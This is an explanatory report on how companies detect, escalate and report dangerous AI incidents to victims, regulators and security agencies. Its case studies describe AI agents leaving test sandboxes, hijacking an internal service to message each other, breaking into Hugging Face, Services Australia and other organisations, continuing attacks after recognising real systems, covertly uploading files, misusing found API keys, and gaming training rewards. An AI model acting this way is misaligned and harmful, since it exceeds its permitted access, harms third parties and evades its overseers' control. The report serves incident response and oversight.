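# Reporting a dangerous AI incident to regulators and security agencies

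## What an AI incident is and who has to hear of it

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits people set for it. The harm can range from a lost file to a death. The first person to learn of the incident, usually an employee of the company that built or runs the system, has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail.

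American aviation has had a confidential reporting scheme since 1975, but AI has little of the kind. In September 2026, the broadcaster CNA reported that no American reporting system generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published that month by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public had learned of that year's incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that AI agents had broken into. Several jurisdictions had reporting laws by then.

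### Incidents, near misses and hazards

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident, and the main disagreement is over whether harm must already have happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that drafts common standards, decided that it must. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could do such harm an "AI hazard".

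The OECD also runs a monitor that collects news reports and uses software to label them. Two of its entries show the difference between an incident and a hazard. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026) concerns a model that wiped users' files and whole operational databases without their consent, and it is labelled an incident. *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (OECD, 2025) concerns deception that researchers found during testing. It counts as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. The deception may well be more useful to know about for someone trying to prevent the next accident.

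Other definitions are wider. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main ones and found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, includes both alleged harms and "near harm". It also found that the European Union's AI Act mostly requires harm to have occurred, while California's law adds one category of deception by a model before any harm occurs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents.

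A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses make up most safety incidents, at least in hospitals. Wei and Heim cite one study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and an estimate from elsewhere in medicine that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. No one knows whether AI failures follow a similar ratio because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, AI has no widely used system for recording near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives two precedents from other fields. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking rules treat them as data for managing risk.

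People who agree that near misses are informative still disagree about whether companies should have to report them. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover them. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), prefers voluntary channels for most of them because it says a broad duty would give officials too many reports and make the serious ones hard to spot. The Forum is an association of large AI developers, which would have to do the reporting, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the worry about volume is real, and Wei and Heim share it.

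Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from the goals, instructions or limits the developer intended, whatever the result. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a small example. A model had answered a question about the sizes of lakes, and the user wanted a source. The model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite it, and did not tell the user. Nobody was harmed in that case, but a model can do a great deal of damage without this kind of misalignment by following a criminal's instructions.

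### Escalating, notifying and disclosing

"Reporting" an incident can mean several things, including escalation, which is telling someone with more authority, inside or outside the organisation. For example, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI announced a procedure in September 2026 under which researchers take cases of misalignment to the company's senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further.

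Notification means telling a particular authority or affected party, usually in confidence, while public disclosure means telling everyone. A company can do one without the other, or can disclose an incident while withholding the victim's name. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company names affected organisations publicly if they agree, and otherwise publishes only a general account (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*). He also said that some governments want to be told only after a deep analysis, while others want to know as soon as the company does.

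The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes formal incident reporting from sharing threat information and responding to incidents, though the three are easily confused in practice. In formal reporting, a company notifies an authority after a defined event. Companies share threat information with one another less formally, and engineers respond to an incident by containing the damage. An authority set up to receive reports may not have anyone able to act on them.

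### Five kinds of event

Whom to notify depends mostly on what happened. Specialists often start by distinguishing safety work, which protects people from the AI system, from security work, which protects the system from people. That distinction helps, but a finer one is more useful for deciding whom to notify.

In one kind of incident, a product in ordinary use harms a person. This happened to the customers who lost their databases to GPT-5.6. A patient sent home untreated because of a faulty diagnostic program would be another example. The person harmed is either a user or someone a user assessed by relying on the product.

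An AI agent, a system that carries out a job in many steps by running programs and using websites, may act outside its task. In July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reported that Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet during hacking exercises and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, which its search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts had missed. The victims of such incidents may never have bought or used the product. Ordinary security reporting handles these incidents badly because, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains, it assumes a malicious attacker and treats the operator of the attacked system as the victim.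 When an agent breaks out of a test, there may be no malicious person involved, and the operator of the AI is the source of the incident.

Misuse by a user is closer to familiar crime. Wei and Heim mention that general-purpose AI helped carry out a $25.6 million fraud and helped people plan attacks with explosives. In these cases, the system did roughly what the user asked.

Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the files containing them and has enough computing power can run the model privately, remove its safeguards with further training, and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copy. An employee could steal the weights by sending the files to an outside server, for example. Unauthorised use of a model without theft of its weights is less serious. Jungco (2026) reported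 in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that, in April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had used its restricted Mythos model through a contractor's systems. A company can cut off that kind of access because the weights never left its control.

Finally, testing may reveal a dangerous capability or discovery before anything has gone wrong. Also in April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of cybersecurity concerns, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* notes. According to CNA, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty under American law to publish it if there is no data breach, no effect on investors or consumers and no industry-specific rule.

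A stolen model and an unreleased capability are not strictly AI incidents, because the system itself has neither hurt anyone nor overstepped its limits. But a person who knows about either one faces the same decision about reporting it, often with more at stake. Security and safety failures also overlap, as when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards and then wrecks someone's property.

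### Who can do what with a report

The value of a report depends on what its recipient can do with it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that society gets little return on its investment in reporting if a report stays in a state agency with limited authority.

The developer, which trained the model, is normally the only party that can repair it. It can retrain the model, add filters, restrict access or withdraw it. Repair is less certain than with ordinary software, because a model's failures are probabilistic and a fix may only make them rarer. The deployer, which uses the model in its work or builds it into a service, can switch that service off and is likely to hear of trouble early. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time,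 the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. Complaints about a chatbot will therefore tend to go to whoever runs it, who has to pass them on.

An affected organisation, such as a company whose servers an agent has entered, must know about the incident before it can fix the vulnerability, change its passwords and warn its customers.

A sector regulator supervises one industry, such as medical devices or cars, and often has the strongest tool of any public body, the power to order a product recalled or taken off the market. To get the facts, it needs clear rules about what companies must disclose. When the American road-safety regulator left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed, and one later recalled vehicles for the fault it had disputed. An AI regulator covers AI across industries. The European Commission's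 AI Office, for example, can investigate developers of general-purpose models, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Office has opened an investigation into one of OpenAI's incidents.

Police and prosecutors can pursue a person who misuses or steals a model, but they have a harder time when an AI agent acts on its own. Fischer and Presta note that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, and they see no clear responsible party in such cases. But CNA says prosecutors could argue that the company knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct. Security agencies are government bodies for intelligence or cyber defence, such as the US National Security Agency or the Australian Signals Directorate. They can warn likely targets in confidence and investigate whether a foreign state was behind a theft.

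Employees and outside researchers have no power to order anything, but employees can escalate what they see, often before anyone else knows. Researchers can find incidents that a company missed and check the company's account of those it found, which is one reason Anthropic shared transcripts with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

A body's power to punish may help prevent harm, but people tell more to a body that cannot fine them. A study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim discuss, found that compulsory reporting of data breaches to American state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because firms became more careful. America's aviation reporting scheme belongs to the aviation regulator, but the space agency NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, and it has received more than two million. But a similar scheme that NASA runs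 for railways had attracted only 23 of some 800 railway companies by 2022.

The likely first recipients for each kind of event are these. Particular laws may add others.

| Event | Likely first recipients | What they can do at once |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a person by a product in use | Deployer and developer; the sector regulator if there is an injury | Switch off the product, warn other users, order a recall |
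| An agent acting outside its task | The developer's senior safety staff; the organisation whose systems it entered; the AI regulator | Stop the agent, close the hole, investigate |
| Misuse by a user | Developer; police; the intended victim | Block the account, prevent the crime, prosecute |
| Theft of model weights | The developer's security team; police; a security agency | Cut off the intruder, trace the copy, warn likely targets |
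| A dangerous capability or discovery found in testing | The developer's senior safety staff; a security agency; the owners of any software at risk | Delay release, repair flaws before others find them |

Deciding how much to tell each of them is harder, because the details an overseer needs are also useful to people the company wants to keep them from. To judge an agent's escape from a test, an official needs to know how strong the barriers were, which flaw the agent exploited, what instructions it had and how long the company took to notice. A hacker could reuse the flaw, a competitor could learn what the unreleased model can do, and a claimant's lawyer could use the timeline. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies stop sharing when they fear penalties, lost advantage or liability. But secrecy can also prevent useful scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena observe that after the July break-in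 at Hugging Face, many of the most useful questions came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, who could ask them only because the basic facts were public.

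## Detecting an incident and escalating it inside the company

Before a company can decide what to tell outsiders, someone inside it has to notice a problem and report it to someone with the authority to act. At OpenAI in 2026, staff noticed warning signs almost two months before the company understood what they meant.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of its safety procedures, lists the ways the company might learn of an incident: automated monitoring, employees, complaints from users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. Response teams contain the damage and look for the cause, and the company decides whether it must report the incident. The order is sensible, but OpenAI sets no time limit for these internal steps.

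### The first hours

The first job is to stop the system or cut it off from anything it could damage, because an agent can do a lot while people are still discussing it. On 19 July 2026, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about activity that turned out to come from agents in a cybersecurity test. Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to the technical report OpenAI later published.

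OpenAI and Anthropic have since tried to rely less on people to stop a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that monitors for a model probing the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if the staff it pages do not answer quickly.

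Stopping halts research that people are waiting for, so a company may hesitate if nobody has been hurt. But OpenAI did stop early in another case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model that a limited group of staff were using for long tasks. In one instance, the model got round restrictions on outside access to upload its work to GitHub, a code-hosting site. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures, so it paused access and built new tests.

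Responders should next preserve the evidence by copying whatever an agent has left behind before they delete it. In July, OpenAI saved files that its agents had stored in an account on another company's service, then removed them. Among the files, its responders found credentials for Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in a few days earlier. That was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents might be responsible. Deleting the files without saving them would probably have delayed the discovery.

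The evidence should include system logs, transcripts of what the model wrote and did, and the model's weights. Investigators need the weights to rerun the model under slightly different conditions. Anthropic has been doing this with its own models to learn whether they knew that the systems they attacked were real. Meanwhile, people have to stop using the model, and it can be hard to find every copy. OpenAI reported that all work with the model family behind the Hugging Face break-in had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version still in light use on 29 July. It moved the saved versions of the model to restricted storage and removed the copies from where researchers had kept them.

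Someone should also record when the company became aware of the incident, because legal deadlines may run from that moment. The date can be hard to settle in a large company. At OpenAI, it could be the day a team first saw odd behaviour, the day an alert reached the on-call staff, the day responders opened a security incident or the day they linked it to Hugging Face, and these dates span eight weeks. Recording all of them, with the names of the people who knew, is safer than picking one and defending it later.

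One named person should be in charge and able to order a shutdown without waiting for everyone to agree. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after its incident and promised to settle who decides whether to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify those affected and allow work to restart.

That person has to judge severity, and the damage so far is a poor guide to it. An agent that has gained control of an internal server may have broken nothing yet. OpenAI is now writing rules under which certain behaviour triggers escalation even if it has caused no harm, including attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of another organisation's security. Anthropic acted on a similar warning sign in February 2026, when it noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier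 version.

The person in charge also needs several kinds of help. Security staff can contain the system, but safety and alignment researchers may be needed to explain why a model behaves as it does. Lawyers have to identify the reporting duties, and executives have to accept the consequences of halting the work. OpenAI eventually brought in all of these people, along with outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike, and regularly briefed a safety committee of its board. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the models' behaviour separately. Almost all of this happened after 19 July, when the break-in was already over.

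### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. Agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of the worker programs that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

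Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training runs leave one another messages on a shared internal service, and some reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI sees both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in ExploitGym | On-call responders trace the activity and advise that the test need not stop |
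| 5 July | The shared service has crashed, and responders find signs that someone has taken control of it | Responders open a security incident, but the leaders responsible do not know about the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | The same people |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI does not notice |
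| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI knows of the break-in but not of its own part in it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders to stop the test | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies compare credentials, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | Both companies |
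| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the incident | The public |

The alert on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in, which began two weeks later. The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders had correctly traced the activity to agents in ExploitGym that were using the internal service as a message board. But the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test, perhaps because the activity looked normal for a hacking test. In fact, the agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, and they kept using it until it crashed on 4 July.

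OpenAI responded more firmly on 5 July, but it treated the event as an ordinary security breach. It took the service offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the vendor about the flaw they had used. These steps were reasonable, but two days later OpenAI restarted the tests, and within about a day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI had repaired the software but had not addressed the agents' readiness to look for a way out. Some of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available.

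The people who restarted the tests might have been more cautious if they had known the history. A team had seen the message board in late May, and responders had seen it again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, about six weeks after the first sighting, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

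OpenAI missed a smaller opportunity on 17 July. By then Hugging Face had blamed an autonomous AI agent for the intrusion, and OpenAI had known for 12 days that its own test environment had been seriously compromised. OpenAI asked Hugging Face about its data but seems not to have asked whether its own agents were the intruder. This is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI had no direct evidence of a link until 20 July. Still, a company that tests hacking agents should check its own logs when another company in its industry reports a break-in by an unidentified agent. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. They had also gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, without knowing who was behind the intrusion.

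OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if that is right, better detection would not have changed what happened on 27 June, when an alert reached the right people and they let the test continue. Responders also needed a rule requiring them to stop the test.

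Anthropic has had a milder version of the same problem. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments (simulated tasks a model practises on), but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and some of the faulty environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which seems a good idea for incident alerts too. A company could require responders to write down their reasons and get a second person's agreement before letting a flagged run continue.

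### Searching old records for incidents nobody noticed

When one developer discloses a new kind of failure, the others should check whether they have had it too. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all such tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday, it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on Monday and published its account on 30 July.

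The review covered 141,006 runs (single attempts at a test) in which Claude could have obtained internet access. All three incidents took place in test environments belonging to an outside company, Irregular. Claude's instructions were to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

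In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model continued the attack after recognising that the system was real.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

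In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hint that newer models behave better, but warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish that.

None of the organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the activity. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so without the review they might never have been discovered. The search also had to be thorough, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. Someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had roughly a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it had mostly checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

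Even so, the first search, in July, was too narrow. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that it missed a case from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found that case in August. In all, it scanned more than 3,000 times as many transcripts as it had in July. The July review was still worthwhile. Because Anthropic began with the likeliest place instead of waiting until it could search everything, two of the three organisations heard about their break-ins within days, while it was still trying to reach the third. A company that copies this approach should start narrow, tell people what it finds, and then widen the search while making clear that its first count may be too low.

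A company can do this kind of search only if it has kept its transcripts. It also needs the cooperation of any outside firm that runs tests for it, because some of the evidence may be on that firm's machines. Anthropic conducted its review with Irregular. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to monitor the tests continuously. If a model goes beyond the scope of the exercise, the monitor should end the run and alert a person.

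### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

A company that detects an incident may not tell anyone outside. OpenAI's disclosures had been haphazard. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* noted that the company had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. Outsiders also revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki.

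The Business Times reported that the company had known about the wiki but had not disclosed it because it did not consider the episode a security incident. According to ITPro, OpenAI admitted in a blog post that it had often waited until it had several cases of misalignment to report together, or had added them to the documents that accompany new models.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, together with reports on six cases. Under this voluntary framework, any employee may flag a possible case and ask the company to publish it. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. A published report should describe the event, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the case and what the company will do next.

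Staff assign each case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out:

- **Ready for disclosure:** the case needs little further investigation, and OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** the case needs more technical review, and the target is 12 business days.
- **Large investigation, or "slow track":** the case is complex and may require a broader safety review or notification of a third party. OpenAI has set no fixed timetable.

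The targets would have shortened the delay in disclosing some of the six cases. In October 2025, a model under test uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file, and the public heard about this 11 months later. The public should now hear about a similar case within two or three weeks, provided that OpenAI counts from when an employee flags it.

The slow track is the weak point because it can hold the cases that matter most to outsiders. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone there. So OpenAI has a target date for disclosing that a model hid a mistake from its user, but none for disclosing that a model broke into another company. In another of the six cases, which falls somewhere in between, a model looked for exposed API keys (credentials that programs use to access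 a service) and used them without permission. A case like that could also wait indefinitely if OpenAI had to trace and warn the keys' owners.

A company has good reason to take time over a complex case, since publishing too early might reveal a flaw that nobody has repaired, and the facts may change. A week after first announcing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was still finding accounts on other services that its agents had used. It also had to clarify that one of the models, which its original notice had called a "pre-release model" (OpenAI, 2026), was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

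These are reasons to delay the full account, but a company can publish a short notice first. OpenAI did so in July, one day after it found the link to Hugging Face, though it had little to gain from waiting because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Anthropic's case is better evidence, because it published four business days after identifying the incidents even though the affected organisations had noticed nothing. Both companies met a six-day target in cases with outside victims. For incidents on the slow track, OpenAI could reasonably set a deadline for the first notice and leave the date of the full report open.

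The framework would also have been of limited use to the team that saw the message board in May. They could have used it to report what they saw, but it is designed for deciding what to publish, and flagging a case does not stop a test. For stopping tests, OpenAI is adding a separate misalignment procedure to its incident response plan.

Other developers have promised less about timing. Anthropic's August post goes into more detail than OpenAI's framework about how to contain and monitor a model during tests, but it contains no deadline for disclosing an incident. OpenAI says the industry has no common standard for disclosing misalignment and wants to develop one with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. In Anthropic's case, nearly all of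 the delay came before anyone at the company had noticed, so a publication deadline would have done little to shorten it, though continuous monitoring of the tests might have helped.

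## Notifying the organisation that was harmed

When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the developer should usually tell that organisation before telling any other outside party. The developer can stop its agent, but only the organisation can fix the vulnerability, search its own logs and warn its users. Even after the agent has stopped, a criminal could exploit the same vulnerability.

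The developer and the victim also each lack part of the evidence. The developer can read what its model typed and what came back, while the victim can see what happened on its server, including anything other intruders did there. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* reports that OpenAI notified the Australian government of a break-in in September 2026, but officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until the company gave them a technical briefing 12 days later.

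Delay has probably become more dangerous. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes an official Australian warning that advanced AI has cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation from days to hours. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said it fell from two and a half years to about 10 hours. The starting points are so far apart that the figures almost certainly measure different things, but both imply that a month is a long time to leave a known flaw open.

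### Whom to contact, and when

Many organisations publish an email address for people who find security flaws. Researchers use it for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the owner privately and publish after an agreed time for repairs. The address is reasonable for reporting a flaw that nobody has exploited, but a poor choice for reporting a break-in, because the staff who read it also get hoaxes and trivial reports and may not check it overnight or at weekends. A developer whose model has entered a system should contact the head of security by name, then telephone to check that the message arrived.

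It is safer for the developer to tell the organisation's security staff and its leaders at the same time than to rely on either to pass the message on. Security staff can repair the flaw but may lack the authority to close a public service or announce a breach. Executives and ministers have that authority but need technical staff to explain the message. If the victim is a government agency, the developer should also tell the country's cyber agency, which can look for the same flaw elsewhere in government.

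Deciding when to notify the organisation is harder. A developer that searches old test records will find activity that looks like an intrusion but is harmless. OpenAI's search in the summer of 2026 covered billions of runs and found activity at four Australian public bodies. At one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the model seems to have downloaded only public material. If companies sent a warning every time a model accessed someone's website, recipients would soon ignore the warnings. An early notice may also identify the wrong flaw, and a company's lawyers may fear that a claimant will quote a mistaken admission in court.

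These are good reasons for the developer to confirm that the model entered someone's system before notifying the owner, but much weaker reasons to wait until it knows everything the model did there. The owner can fix the security flaw without knowing how many files the model read. It can also save logs that it might otherwise delete on a routine schedule. The developer can mark its early findings as provisional and correct them later.

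### How OpenAI told Australia

Services Australia, which administers the country's universal health insurance scheme, Medicare, ran a website where researchers could look up Medicare statistics. Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an experimental OpenAI model was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model had trouble getting the figures and found a way into the non-public part of the service. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

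Nobody noticed the break-in for almost eight weeks. OpenAI discovered it during the search it began after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. That date comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what each side did next from these documents.

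HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, drawing on the Guardian's reporting, notes that OpenAI did not raise the matter on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Either OpenAI had failed to escalate the incident to Altman by then, or he knew about it and missed an easy opportunity to raise it.

At 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public address for reporting security flaws. This was 84 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded it. The email went unread for nearly 36 hours, until security staff made their daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. Services Australia told the country's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's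 *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email.

OpenAI's security team did well to name the service in its email, explain how the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and list several things the model had done. The team also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it introduced all this as a "security vulnerability", which a hurried reader could have mistaken for another tip about a weak website.

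The email's content was a worse problem. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But in its public statement 18 days later, as reported by IT-Online, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Anyone at Services Australia who relied on the email would have had less reason to change the agency's passwords.

### OpenAI's failures and the government's

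The Signals Directorate received the report 89 days after the break-in. OpenAI recorded the incident 55 days after the break-in and emailed Services Australia 29 days later. The agency then took five days to read the email, check the claim and report it to the Directorate. Most of the avoidable delay was OpenAI's. If it had sent the same email on 12 August, the Directorate would have known about four weeks sooner, even if the agency had been just as slow. If the agency had read the email at once and passed it straight on, the Directorate would have known five days sooner.

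OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The notice was still wrong about credentials after four weeks of checking, which weakens that defence. If OpenAI found the credentials only after it sent the email, it could have sent the same incomplete account in August and corrected it in September.

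OpenAI has since more or less accepted this. It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Fischer and Presta note that it admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had learnt it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. It is also reviewing tests as far back as November 2025, so it may yet notify other organisations.

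Kwon also conceded that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*. Treating it as technical probably explains the choice of inbox, since a security engineer who finds a flaw in someone's website would normally write to such an address. But OpenAI had also broken into a government computer, and someone senior at the company needed to tell a senior official in Canberra.

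After speaking to Altman, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was unacceptable. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that when OpenAI later apologised, Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

The government also had failures. Its systems did not detect the intrusion in June, and the government might never have learned of the intrusion without OpenAI's email. The portal was old, and Gallagher has since had its data moved to a better-protected site. Gallagher also admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better. Staff checked it once a day, and it attracted hoaxes.

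IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* summarises an earlier audit, which found that Services Australia had processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Those breaches involved clients' personal information, so the finding is only weak evidence of how the agency handles outside warnings. Still, a developer should not assume that a large public agency will act quickly on an email just because it is important.

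Albanese told the public about the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), two weeks after OpenAI's email. 2GB's *'Why now?'* (2026) reports that an opposition spokesman, Andrew Hastie, accused the government of lacking transparency too. The tabled messages give his complaint some support, since government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. But the comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair, because the government needed some time to secure the portal and understand what had happened, and no patient had to take precautions in the meantime.

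### What Australia has done since

Albanese set up a taskforce, led by his own department, to carry out a rapid review. Under the department's *Terms of Reference*, the taskforce was to advise on what AI companies should have to report and how, how agencies should share the information, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. On 10 November, the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how the taskforce divided the blame.

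The recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, although Albanese said that reporting would be mandatory and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* described a duty to report immediately. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans national AI standards by the end of 2026 and legislation in 2027.

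For victims, the most useful Australian proposal is a time limit for telling affected parties about misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the government has not decided how long the limit will be, and that companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties. The plans also include a new AI safety regulator, clearer rules on how agencies pass on incident reports, and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system.

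The effect of a notification deadline will depend largely on when it starts to run. If it starts when a company has finished validating its findings, OpenAI's 29 days might comply with even a very short deadline. It would be better to start it when the company has good reason to believe that its model entered someone else's system. Even then, the deadline would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion.

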